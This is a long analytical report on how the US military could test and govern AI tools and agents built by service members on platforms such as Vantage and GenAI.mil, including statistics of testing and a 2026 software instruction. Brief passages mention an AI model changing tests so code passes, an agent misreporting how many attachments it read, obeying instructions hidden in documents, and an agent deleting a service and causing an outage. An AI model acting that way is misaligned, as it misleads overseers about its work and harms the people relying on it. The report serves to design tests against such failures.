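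The application inherits real protection from the platform, which runs inside a defined boundary on a military network and identifies each user. The platform's owner has to arrange vulnerability scans, penetration tests, and reviews of its code and settings. NIPRGPT's approval similarly covered encryption, logging, two-step login and the sensitivity of the data it could hold. A sergeant could not reproduce any of this alone, and making a security official examine it again for every small app would be wasteful.

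Some protections depend on what the builder does. The application owner manages access to the data in the app, so a builder with legitimate access to personnel records could still share a table of them too widely. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is more cautious than the Army about inherited protections, and tells teams to work out which ones a model can get from the infrastructure beneath it. The guide doesn't cover performance and refers readers to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit for that.

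Inherited approval leaves open whether a tool is accurate, fair and fit for the decisions people make with it. Suppose VECTOR tells a staff sergeant that she ranks in the top third of her peers. The platform can confirm her identity and encrypt the answer, but it cannot establish whether the ranking is correct, whether the estimate is equally good for cooks and intelligence analysts, or whether it is sound enough for her to turn down a difficult posting because of it.

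The Army's rule also avoids the mission-by-mission approvals that Carroll described. The Army draws the boundary around the whole platform, so it can treat promotion advice and ammunition forecasts as two uses of one approved system. That makes sense for encryption, which works the same way in both, but much less sense for the consequences of a wrong answer, which depend on the use.

Under the low-code guidance, nobody is responsible for filling this gap. An application sponsor handles requirements, funding and oversight, and an application owner handles maintenance and data access. A senior "functional sponsor" accepts risk and confirms that the platform meets the organisation's needs, but the guidance does not require this person to confirm that each application gives correct answers. Platform owners report to Garciga's office every quarter on deployment speed, user numbers and security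 incidents.

Other Army rules require record-keeping but only recommend testing. Under the 2024 guidance, people who produce a generative AI tool "should" test it in a controlled environment, document their training data and use a suitable risk framework. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), which also covers low-code platforms, states that application owners, such as a sergeant with a popular app, "must" capture prompts and outputs, decide which are official records, and document their reasons.

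### The tests VECTOR would have needed

A reviewer would have to start with VECTOR's data sources, because the Army and the message gave incompatible accounts of them. Vantage administrators could list every dataset the app could read and who had given permission. If the list contained no board results, the reviewer would ask VECTOR to compare an invented soldier with real peers. A safe tool would decline, but a language model with no data could easily produce a confident percentage, and soldiers who had read the message would have good reason to believe it. The reviewer would also have to check that the regulations in the app were current.

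If VECTOR did have board results, the next test would compare its predictions with what boards decided. The reviewer would let it use results up to a certain year and withhold the following year's. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because if a board promotes 20 per cent of candidates, a tool that predicts failure for everybody is right 80 per cent of the time. It would be better to check whether about 30 in 100 of the soldiers to whom VECTOR gave a 30 per cent chance were promoted, and then do the same for other predicted chances.

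Research for the Air Force suggests that a tool could pass such a test. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) used the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel. Simple models that looked for key terms did about as well as deep learning, and people could see which phrases drove each prediction. In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended the work to senior enlisted airmen and got the best results by combining report text with personnel data. Both teams had the kind of records the Army says VECTOR lacked.

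If the model became widely used, soldiers would learn which phrases go with promotion. Their superiors might then put those phrases in everyone's evaluation, and the phrases would stop distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones. A model that predicted last year's board well could therefore fail on next year's, so the reviewer would need to repeat the test after every board.

VECTOR's evaluation drafts need a separate test because there is no board result to compare them with. Raters could give VECTOR their notes on 50 soldiers and mark every statement in its drafts that the notes do not support. A busy rater might well sign a draft that contains an invented achievement, which could help one soldier at the expense of another.

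An average error rate can also hide a failure concentrated in one group. This happened with an Army algorithm that screens records to decide which officers to invite to a command selection board. One year it left out military intelligence officers because of the way their branch worded its evaluations, and staff had to invite more than 30 officers it had missed, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. Suppose there were 1,000 qualified officers and the algorithm wrongly dropped 30. Its overall error rate would be only 3 per cent, but if all 30 came from a branch with 60 qualified officers, the error rate for that branch would be 50 per cent.

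The Army now tells its algorithm for scoring enlisted evaluations to disregard branch, rank and any sign of ethnicity in a soldier's name. This is sensible but may not prevent a repeat, because an evaluation's wording can reveal a soldier's branch even when the label is gone. The reviewer has to compare error rates between groups, which is difficult when the groups are small. If VECTOR misjudged six of 30 soldiers in a rare specialty, the true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 39 per cent. It might take several years of results to tell whether VECTOR was less accurate for that specialty.

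To check the privacy promise of separate sessions, a tester could open two accounts, enter a distinctive invented fact in one and try to extract it from the other. The anonymous statistics need a different test. Suppose VECTOR reports that six soldiers in a specialty have an average board score of 80, and that the average is 78 without the one who serves in Alaska. The six scores total 480 and the other five total 390, so the soldier in Alaska scored 90. A rule against reporting on very small groups helps, but the tester also has to compare overlapping groups. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told DefenseScoop of a related worry that such a tool might reveal personal information from the database behind it.

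The sergeant could do the drafting and session tests with a few volunteers. The board comparisons need records that only the Army's personnel organisation can release, and someone with the statistical training to interpret them. One way to divide the work is to follow the recommendation in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) to start with limited uses and gradually expand a system's scope and consequences. VECTOR could have begun as a writing aid that cited published regulations, with the peer comparison switched off until the personnel organisation had tested it.

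### The "safe playground" and its critics

Garciga wants to make mistakes harmless by giving soldiers a "safe playground" with soft ground, a fence and cameras, where they can experiment freely because the platform keeps adversaries out and data in. He told DefenseScoop that technical limits "usually catch" people who try something they shouldn't, such as intelligence work on a platform that isn't ready for it. The remedy is then mostly training, he said, and he accepts that there will be some missteps. Davis's tools are good evidence of the benefits. Without a contract, Davis, a maintenance officer with no experience of the platform, solved a problem that his battalion had been handling with tedious staff work.

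Technical limits work for mistakes that a computer can recognise, such as a request for a forbidden dataset. They don't stop a dashboard from counting the wrong trucks, because it makes no forbidden request. VECTOR is also weak evidence that monitoring works. The Army has not said whether a technical limit or a person who read the message prompted the suspension, and either way, soldiers had already seen a promise that the Army says was false.

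Haelig argued that the rush to adopt AI causes tools to miss the procedures and review they would otherwise get, and that unclear rules encourage people to release them too early. Because VECTOR's task was administrative, he called the episode a sign of "a healthy ecosystem" and worried more about unapproved tools in combat. Lynch wanted tools like VECTOR to be verified and validated, but with no more restrictions than safety requires, because long delays would discourage builders.

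Garciga agrees with the critics more than his metaphor suggests. In July 2025 he told Breaking Defense that federal rules were "a little bit behind the curve" on language models and that the Army was sure to miss some things. The remaining dispute is whether soldiers should share tools widely while the rules catch up. The risk seems acceptable for a writing aid. But a commander may use a readiness figure to decide who boards an aircraft, and checking the tool that produces it for a day before the brigade adopts it would be only a short delay.

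The Army would first have to know which tools exist. Garciga said his biggest challenge was the Army's size, especially when trying to spot duplicate projects. In *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'*, Sulzona and Daker (2026) wrote that units duplicated work partly because the Vantage home page had not been updated for more than two years, so soldiers didn't know about existing tools. The 2024 guidance had already advised commands to register all their AI investments in an Army database.

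Official competitions are also producing more of these tools. *Soldiers don't wait for AI. They build it* (Sulzona and Daker, 2026) describes a contest in April 2026 in which 42 teams trained for two days, then spent two days building AI workflows on Vantage. One entry forecast when evaluations were due, a task close to VECTOR's. Judges could award up to 30 points for mission impact, 25 for technical depth, 25 for innovation, 15 for execution and 5 for collaboration between people and AI. They may have considered accuracy under execution, but neither accuracy nor fairness had its own points. The scale for technical depth ranked fully automated action highest.

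The first contest in the series, held in February, was for a new Vantage home page. The Army tested the winning designs with real users for four weeks before choosing what to adopt. The AI contest ended on 10 April, and its winning workflows were live on the platform by 14 April.

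## Half a million agents on GenAI.mil

The Army's AI contest in April 2026 had 42 teams. A month earlier, GenAI.mil had given the Pentagon's whole workforce of about three million much the same ability to build AI tools, and by one count users have since made more than half a million agents. No test organisation could examine that many one at a time, but they all run on a handful of commercial models, so testers could centrally check some of what each agent does.

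### The platform and its users

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, led the work, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) release *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Users log in from the unclassified network with a military access card. Some Pentagon staff thought the invitation that popped up on their screens was a cybersecurity test (Lopez, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, 2025). Hegseth then emailed the whole workforce to say that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

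OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled that the label was illegal, but Claude is still not on the site.

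GenAI.mil passed one million users in just over a month, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a Google vice president. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the next day, takes its figure from another senior official. At least one of these numbers is wrong or out of date, because the site can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history. Mazol's is probably out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in early July.

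Officials may also have exaggerated the growth. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said there were just 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). But NIPRGPT alone had reached about 700,000 people by the time it closed that month. Michael also said in June that 1.5 million people used AI "every day", three times Mazol's later figure for daily users.

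### What goes into an agent

Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026. At a July workshop at Tinker Air Force Base, instructors showed how a service member could build an agent around a single document, such as the Air Force's instruction on uniforms and appearance, according to Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. A supervisor could then ask the agent whether a particular badge is allowed instead of searching the instruction.

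The quickest way to build this agent is to describe it in a sentence or two and let Gemini write the first version. The builder can also fill in the fields by hand. Google Cloud's manual for the commercial version lists a name, a description, detailed instructions, a choice of model, data sources and tools, uploaded files, suggested opening questions and a schedule. A complicated agent can pass work to subagents, each with its own instructions. The builder then chats with the agent in a preview window and clicks "Create". The manual advises builders to test at every stage but sets no minimum number of test questions or pass mark.

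The uploaded files matter as much as the instructions. On every turn of the conversation, Gemini loads them into its context window, the text a model can take in at one time, so it works from the copy the builder uploaded. If the Air Force changes its rules on beards in October, an agent with the September file will keep giving the old answer until someone replaces the file.

In the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, officials said that agents could carry out tasks in several steps, take in various data sources and go to teams "for immediate deployment". Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, found the tool much more limited when he tried it. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, he described an agent that wrote a news brief every morning but could not email it to anyone, even him. It could use public sources and uploaded files but not email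 or SharePoint, where many offices keep their documents. It also remembered nothing from one chat to the next.

These limits, which Schaeffer regards as defects, are also a strong safeguard. If an adversary hides an instruction in a document, the agent may write something false, but it can't send the unit's files to anyone. A person has to read and pass on whatever it produces. Agents with more freedom have done more damage. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) cites a reported case in which an Amazon agent tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. Google's commercial version can already connect to a user's email, and users like Schaeffer are asking for similar connections on GenAI.mil. Each new connection would change what testers have to look for.

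Sharing an agent was also awkward when Schaeffer tried it, because he had to add colleagues one by one and they had to know where to find it in a menu. In the commercial version, administrators decide whether employees can share agents freely or need an administrator's approval first, according to Google Cloud's overview of agents. Administrators can also suspend an agent, which leaves it visible with an explanation, or delete it. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published which of these settings it uses. Requiring approval before an agent is shared would be useful, because sharing is when people who did not choose its instructions or files start to rely on them.

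The Pentagon has published little about logging either. Officials can count sessions (one person using one agent once), so the platform must record when people use agents. To investigate a wrong answer, a tester would need the question, the answer, the model version, and the agent's instructions and files as they stood that day. It is unclear whether GenAI.mil keeps all of these, and for how long.

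### How many agents there are

The half-million figure comes from *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated advertisement that Google sponsored on Defense One. Google sells the product, so it has an interest in a large number. The page reports that users made over 40,000 agents in the first week and have since deployed more than half a million. It also reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, had expected only a handful in all.

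No official seems to have publicly confirmed half a million agents, and official figures are lower or vaguer. In mid-April an unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that users had built 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions. By early May the figure was "hundreds of thousands", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and CDAO (2026) repeated that phrase on 26 June. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) still gave "more than 100,000".

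The number of agents rose oddly fast in the spring. If the Google page is right about the first week, users built about 63,000 agents in the next four weeks, or roughly 16,000 a week. To reach even 200,000 by early May, they would have had to build at least twice as fast. A surge is possible, but officials may also have changed what they counted, since in April they described the agents as "built" and in May as "deployed". Officials didn't explain in any of these statements whether the total includes deleted agents, or private ones that their makers tried once. ChatGPT's custom GPTs, which are also chatbots with a user's own instructions and files, arrived too late to be included in any of these official counts.

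Half a million is still a reasonable number to plan with. If it is too high today, it may not be for long, and testing agents one by one would be unworkable even with 100,000 of them.

### Training, rules and checks

At launch, a green banner told users what information they could enter, and the site reminded them to double-check its answers. Officials had cleared Gemini for Impact Level 5, a security rating that covers sensitive but unclassified information. CDAO said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but it gave no measurement. Search can help with public facts but will not correct a misreading of a unit's own leave policy.

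CDAO offered free training from the start, and Google added regular sessions and office hours. Few users seem to have taken part. By March, 26,000 people had completed training, about 2 per cent of the 1.2 million who had used the site, according to the news site Parameter. By June, 50,000 had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, DefenseScoop reported. There was clearly demand, since the Tinker workshop filled its seats and latecomers stood along the walls. Instructors there told attendees that they remained accountable for checking what an agent produced.

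Michael thinks the rules are adequate. He told an audience in June that the policies were clear and that "the same rules apply to your web browser". The comparison works for forbidden uses, such as searching for something the Pentagon has banned, but it is a poor one for reliability. A reader can see a web page's address and judge who wrote it. An agent writes new text, which an officer may paste into a staff estimate for a colonel who doesn't know where it came from.

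Other officials also answered questions about safety by pointing to security. The unnamed official told Breaking Defense that the Impact Level 5 approval showed that the agents met "rigorous security controls". As with VECTOR, that approval does not cover whether the agents' answers are right. But Robert Malpass, a deputy at CDAO who described himself as being "on team 'Go Fast,'" praised a test and evaluation team that had been "working tirelessly on how to evaluate" the safety and reliability of AI workflows. His wording suggests that the team was still developing its methods after users had built 100,000 agents.

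The Pentagon has since placed technical experts with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division through a GenAI.mil Task Force led by two captains, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. The task force's job is to speed up adoption, but its experts are also well placed to help unit staff write tests. In September Stanley said that the Pentagon needed to be "more deliberate" about whether its models were fit for purpose, though his main concern was the growing shortage of computing capacity.

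### The cost of testing every agent

An agent with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent tries without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident, a tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only one time in 20, which means solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the answer is

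*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Thirty clean tries put the failure rate below about 10 per cent, and 300 put it below about 1 per cent.

Testing 500,000 agents 300 times each would require 150 million tests. GenAI.mil was running about 180,000 agent sessions a week in April, so at that rate the tests would take 16 years. The Pentagon could run the tests faster if it had spare computing capacity, but someone would still have to score the answers. At one minute per answer, scoring would take 2.5 million hours, or nearly 1,400 working years.

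A quick human review of every agent is also infeasible. At one hour each, the reviews would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years of 1,800 hours. The three people who were overseeing responsible AI at the Pentagon in February 2026 would need more than 90 years, and a full office of ten would need 28. In an hour, a reviewer could read an agent's instructions, check that its files were current and ask it perhaps 20 questions. Even if the agent answered them all correctly, 20 questions would be too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 14 per cent.

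Three hundred tries is also a crude test. An agent that fails only once in 200 tries, twice as good as the standard requires, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 and being rejected. Allowing one failure would help, but the tester would then need about 475 tries to support the same claim. The test also passes some agents it should reject. If every one of the 500,000 agents failed exactly 1 per cent of the time, about 25,000 of them would get through 300 tries without a failure.

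The total of 150 million assumes that all the agents are different and that people use them all. Neither is likely. Many squadrons may build an agent on the same instruction about uniforms, and a tester could treat agents with identical instructions, files and settings as one. But an agent built on last year's edition needs its own test, even if everything else is the same.

Excluding abandoned agents would probably reduce the number much further. The April figures average fewer than 11 sessions per agent, and a popular agent can have thousands in a week, so the typical agent must have had very few. The rest would have had about one session each, for example, if 1 per cent of the agents accounted for 90 per cent of the sessions. If, say, only one agent in 50 is in regular use, 10,000 agents remain. They would need three million tries, and an hour's review of each would take under six working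 years. Six reviewers could finish those reviews in a year, although someone would first have to decide which agents to send them.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that the test questions resemble real ones, and it is too optimistic if either assumption is false. Asking the uniform agent the same question 300 times shows only how consistently it answers that question. Suppose nine in ten real questions are routine and the agent always gets them right, but it fails on one in five unusual questions, such as a request for a religious exemption. Its true failure rate is 2 per cent, but a tester who asks only routine questions will never see a failure.

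The agent also has to stay the same throughout the tries. Google's models on GenAI.mil were upgraded to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the platform's first months, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models will bring more updates. Strictly speaking, each model update restarts the count. With one update a month, 150 million tries would become 1.8 billion a year.

Finally, 1 per cent is an arbitrary standard. A failure rate of 10 per cent, which would take only thirty tries to test for, may be tolerable in an agent that suggests wording for award citations, because the person who signs the citation knows the soldier. Even 1 per cent may be too high for an agent that totals the ammunition a battalion needs.

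### What a test of the shared model can settle

Most of these calculations treat each agent as a separate machine, but an agent is a small set of instructions and files added to a model that it shares with thousands of others. A central team could test Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for the faults that any agent would inherit. For example, it could measure how often a model invents a regulation, overlooks a paragraph in the middle of a long file or obeys an instruction hidden in a document. Thirty thousand tries without a given fault would put its rate below 0.01 per cent. Three models would need 90,000 tries, about as many as the agent sessions GenAI.mil ran in half a week in April. Units can't do this testing themselves, and it would be wasteful for them to try.

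A central test can't show whether the unit uploaded the right edition of the uniform instruction, or whether the builder's instructions make the agent worse. A builder who is tired of hedged answers may tell an agent always to answer yes or no, and a model that would otherwise have reported that the document was unclear will then pick one. The risk also depends on how people use the output, since a draft that is harmless as a planner's first attempt is dangerous if the planner forwards it unread. This may matter more when GenAI.mil reaches the secret and top secret networks, as Mazol says it will. As of June, according to Michael, its users were average employees and not the troops fighting under Central Command.

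General benchmark scores are weak evidence about a particular agent. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites results from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that AI systems can complete. The best systems now succeed about half the time on tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours. But Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts and failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Claude is not on GenAI.mil, but the models there are probably uneven too. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, argues that commanders should judge an agent by its record on the mission's tasks, but nobody has such a record for most staff agents.

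A model's rate of bad guesses in the field depends on how often users ask questions it can't answer, as well as on its benchmark score. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model guesses wrongly on half of the questions it can't answer. If the uniform agent can't answer one in 50 of the questions supervisors ask it, 1 per cent of its answers will be bad guesses. If one question in five is about local rules that the document doesn't cover, the figure will be 10 per cent. A benchmark's cheating rate is even harder to apply to the field, because the ways a model can cheat depend on the task. In a coding test, a model can cheat by changing the test so that its program passes. An agent that summarises documents has no test to change, but it may report that it has read all 40 attachments when it has read 25. To detect that, a tester would have to put something in attachment 38 that ought to appear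 in the summary.

### When every agent has the same fault

Agents that share a model also share its failures. If an update to Gemini raised the failure rate of a typical agent from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the number of bad sessions at April's level of use would rise from about 1,800 a week to 5,400. Hardly any unit would notice, because the average agent had fewer than two sessions a week and its users would meet a failure only about once every 20 weeks. A central team that collected error reports from the whole platform could see the change within days, provided users had a simple way to report wrong answers and used it.

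Shared faults also weaken cross-checks. If two agents make mistakes independently, each 1 per cent of the time, they will both be wrong on about one question in 10,000. If both run on Gemini and misread the same sentence for the same reason, they may both be wrong on nearly one in 100, and a staff officer who sees them agree will be more confident in the answer. Officials say that adding ChatGPT and Grok gives users "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez put it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Models from three companies are a better check than three copies of one model, but they have learned from much of the same public text, so their mistakes probably overlap. All three would also repeat an error in a file that the user gives them.

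Highland sees consistency as one of the main benefits of agents. Two squadrons may read the uniform instruction differently today, and an agent could give the whole force the same answer. That is attractive for uniforms, but disagreement between squadrons is also how people find out that a rule is ambiguous. If the whole force got the same wrong answer, the error would be harder to spot.

Shared documents raise the same issue. CDAO is moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. This should help with one of the worst problems, outdated files, because agents can look up the current regulation instead of relying on last year's copy. But if CDAO is slow to replace a cancelled policy, every agent that searches the collection can cite it. The collection is still probably safer than thousands of private copies, because CDAO can correct it once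 for everyone.

The platform could reduce the danger from updates by storing a small test with each agent. The builder would write ten questions with correct answers, and GenAI.mil would run them before moving the agent to a new model. If an update broke one answer in five, the ten questions would catch the fault 89 per cent of the time. If it broke one answer in 100, they would catch the fault only about 10 per cent of the time, so the central tests would still have to cover rare faults. Writing the questions would take the builder perhaps half an hour. Testing all 500,000 agents would take five million runs per update, more than half a year of agent traffic at April's rate, but the platform could skip any agent that nobody had opened in the past month.

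## The 2026 software instruction: evidence in place of approval gates

Since 8 September 2026 the Pentagon has had a rule that seems to require a test for every agent. The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, "Accelerated Mission Software", requires a performance benchmark that each "AI-enabled capability" must meet before deployment. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August. Most of its 37 pages concern ordinary software, and its general aim is to replace one-off approvals with a steady supply of evidence. Software factories already work roughly this way. Soldiers who build alone mostly don't, and the instruction is hard to apply to them.

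### Who and what it covers

The instruction applies to "all software throughout its lifecycle", including programmes outside the acquisition system, whatever they cost. It also mentions low-code platforms. This is a change from the rules on operational testing, which start from an acquisition programme.

One exclusion covers software that the Pentagon funds from its early research and prototype budgets. The exclusion ends when the software moves into "acquisition or operational use", but the glossary doesn't define operational use. The Army's chatbot CamoGPT was officially still a prototype when it had 75,000 users. If it was funded with research money, somebody would have to decide whether routine work by thousands of staff counted as operational use, and it is hard to see how it wouldn't. A tool that a sergeant builds in working hours probably never qualifies for the exclusion, because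 no research budget funds it.

Under the instruction, officials are to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level" and trust teams to move fast while automated evidence shows whether the software works and complies with the rules. The instruction names no rank or type of unit. Small teams have authority over technical choices and tools, within set limits on architecture and security, but an authorising official still decides whether to accept the security risk. A battalion can therefore decide how its agent works, but the instruction is much less clear about whether it can also decide that the agent works well enough.

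### Evidence as a condition of operation

All software on Pentagon networks must now have machine-readable evidence, meaning files in a standard format that another program can check. The evidence must show what components the software contains, whether anyone could have tampered with it during the build, and how secure it is. Davies's office sets the formats, and security officials must use the evidence when they assess risk.

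Like a factory's security scans, this evidence does not address whether the software gives correct answers. The instruction covers accuracy separately, in its rules on testing and on AI.

Teams are supposed to get much of the evidence from a shared catalogue called the Enterprise Digital Arsenal. It lists authorised development platforms, automated pipelines, cloud services and reusable components from across the Pentagon. The main providers are the military departments and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing. A team that builds on a platform from the catalogue gets its scans and component lists automatically, and officials elsewhere are to accept them without repeating the work.

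The instruction is ambiguous about whether teams must use the catalogue. One heading refers to "mandated use", but according to a later passage, platforms should win customers through value, security and speed. Factory staff had complained about forced mergers, so the softer wording may be deliberate. The instruction also doesn't list individual platforms, so it is unclear whether GenAI.mil or Vantage belongs in the catalogue.

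The instruction also requires testers to plan tests early, watch development as it happens, and accept "validated automated test artifacts", security scans, performance data and measurements from live use. Developmental and operational testers can collect data at the same event, though they still evaluate it separately. This should save much repeated work, which matters to an independent test office that has lost most of its staff. But the instruction doesn't specify who validates an automated test, or whether the tool's author may do it.

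In addition to automated cybersecurity evidence, development teams must arrange periodic tests by independent government testers, who check the earlier findings and look for ways to attack the software. There is no similar requirement for independent tests of an AI tool's accuracy.

### The rules on AI

The AI rules deal with two different things: AI that writes software, and software that contains AI.

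Under the instruction, developers stay "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of AI-written code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. The instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input". Someone must review it for logical errors, subtle bugs and security holes, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. The text doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer, so a lone builder could apparently approve her own changes, even to code she can't read.

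Developers may enter non-public military information only into approved AI services on Pentagon systems. Contracts for the services they use for the Pentagon's own software must prohibit vendors from training outside models on government data or prompts, and officials must be able to audit how people use the services.

When software contains AI, the responsible service or agency must work out the risks of that particular use and define measurable benchmarks. It must verify that the tool meets these benchmarks before deployment and monitor them for as long as the tool is in use. It must also look for unintended bias and tell the people concerned if it finds any. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

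A benchmark that a tool must meet before deployment is still an approval gate, even though the instruction elsewhere tells officials to treat testing as continuous, not as a "final gate". The requirement came after users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and the instruction neither exempts existing tools nor sets a deadline for testing them.

### A battalion's repair agent

In a hypothetical battalion, 40 vehicles are waiting for repair, and the maintenance warrant officer builds an agent on GenAI.mil to rank them. Each morning a clerk uploads a spreadsheet of faults, days out of service and parts on order, along with the commander's list of vehicles for the next exercise. The agent returns a ranking with a one-line reason for each vehicle, and the mechanics work down the list. The warrant officer also used Gemini to write a short script that tidies the spreadsheet before the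 clerk uploads it.

The table goes through the main requirements, on the generous assumption that all of them apply to her.

| Requirement | What the platform can supply | What the warrant officer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the work process and look for existing software first | A list of shared agents, if someone keeps it current | A check that no other battalion has such a tool and that a simple sort would not do |
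| Evidence of components, build and security | The vendor's component list and scans, and the site's own approval | A list of what she added: the instructions, files and script |
| An approved AI service | Contract terms and access for auditors | Nothing, as long as she stays on the site |
| Review of AI-written code | Little, unless the script goes through a pipeline | A careful reading of the script by someone who understands it |
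| Human approval of safety-critical changes | Nothing | A decision on what is safety-critical, such as the handling of brake faults, and a recorded approval |
| A benchmark, met before deployment | General test results for the model | A measure, a pass mark, test cases and results |
| Monitoring during use | Session counts, delays and error messages | Regular comparisons with mechanics' own rankings |
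| A check for unintended bias | Nothing specific to vehicles | A comparison between companies, in case terse fault reports push one company's vehicles down the list |
| A record of models and data | The model's name and version, if the site displays them | Dated copies of the instructions and test spreadsheets |
| Reporting of custom-made code | Nothing automatic | Details for her service to enter in the Pentagon's software register |

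The platform is most useful for security, as it was with VECTOR. It can give her almost no evidence about whether the ranking is good, because nobody at Google or the Pentagon's AI office knows which of her trucks matter most.

The instruction makes "DoW Components" responsible for defining the benchmark, which in the warrant officer's case means the Army. The Army could write one benchmark for all agents that rank vehicles. Until it does, she will probably have to define her own. She understands repairs better than any central office, but it's easy to pick a bad measure.

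Suppose she asks three experienced mechanics to agree on a ranking and scores the agent by how many pairs of vehicles it puts in the same order. Forty vehicles make 780 pairs. If the agent matches the mechanics exactly, except that it puts their most urgent vehicle last, only the 39 pairs that include that vehicle are wrong, and the agent scores 95 per cent. Counting how many of the mechanics' top ten appear in the agent's top ten is hardly better, since the same ranking gets nine out of ten. She needs a separate rule for serious errors. For example, it could require the agent to put all of the mechanics' top three in its own top ten and to keep every vehicle on the list.

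She could test the agent on spreadsheets from 60 past mornings that she did not look at while writing its instructions. If it made no serious errors, she could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious errors was below about 5 per cent, provided those mornings resembled future ones. If three mechanics each produced a ranking for every morning, at ten minutes per ranking, they would need 30 hours in total. That is a lot for a busy workshop, but much less than they would waste by spending a month on the wrong vehicles.

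She should test a plain spreadsheet formula on the same 60 mornings, putting the commander's vehicles first and then sorting by days out of service. If the formula does as well as the agent, the battalion should use the formula, because its output never varies and it is far easier to test. This fits the instruction, under which developers should favour "simplicity and testability" and look for existing software before making something new.

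Monitoring is hard because the site can't detect a bad ranking. She could record how often the mechanics change the order, but people who have already read the list may go along with it. A better check is to have one mechanic make a ranking before opening the agent's. If serious errors rise to one list in ten, a weekly check has a 34 per cent chance of catching one within four weeks and 72 per cent within 12. Daily checks would have an 88 per cent chance of catching one in 20 working days, but the agent would then save hardly any work. The instruction uses the words "continuously monitored" without giving an interval.

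The warrant officer can at least repeat the 60-morning test whenever the model changes, but only if she knows it has changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, GenAI.mil's managers will know about important updates in advance, but they would still have to tell the people who built agents on the old model.

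### Whether an agent counts as software

The table treats every requirement as applying to the repair agent, but the instruction's wording leaves this unclear. The instruction defines software as computer programs made up of instructions, rules or statements that cause a computer to perform an operation. The warrant officer's instructions to Gemini are in English, but they cause a computer to rank vehicles, so a lawyer could argue that they form a program. Another lawyer could reply that Gemini is the program and that the warrant officer is only using it, as an accountant uses a spreadsheet. The reference to low-code platforms doesn't help much, because it mentions only the platforms, not what people make on them.

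The answer may differ from clause to clause:

- **Evidence for operation.** This requirement covers "all software", so it depends directly on the definition. If the agent is software, it needs a component list, but component lists are for code libraries and the instruction doesn't explain how to list a prompt or an uploaded regulation.
- **AI-written code.** The script clearly counts. If Gemini also drafted the agent's English instructions, they affect the ranking at least as much as the script does, but the text mentions only "software code, scripts, and automated tests".
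- **Benchmarks.** This clause refers to an "AI-enabled capability", a broader phrase that the glossary does not define. A tool that uses a language model to rank vehicles fits it easily, so this is the clause most likely to cover the agent.
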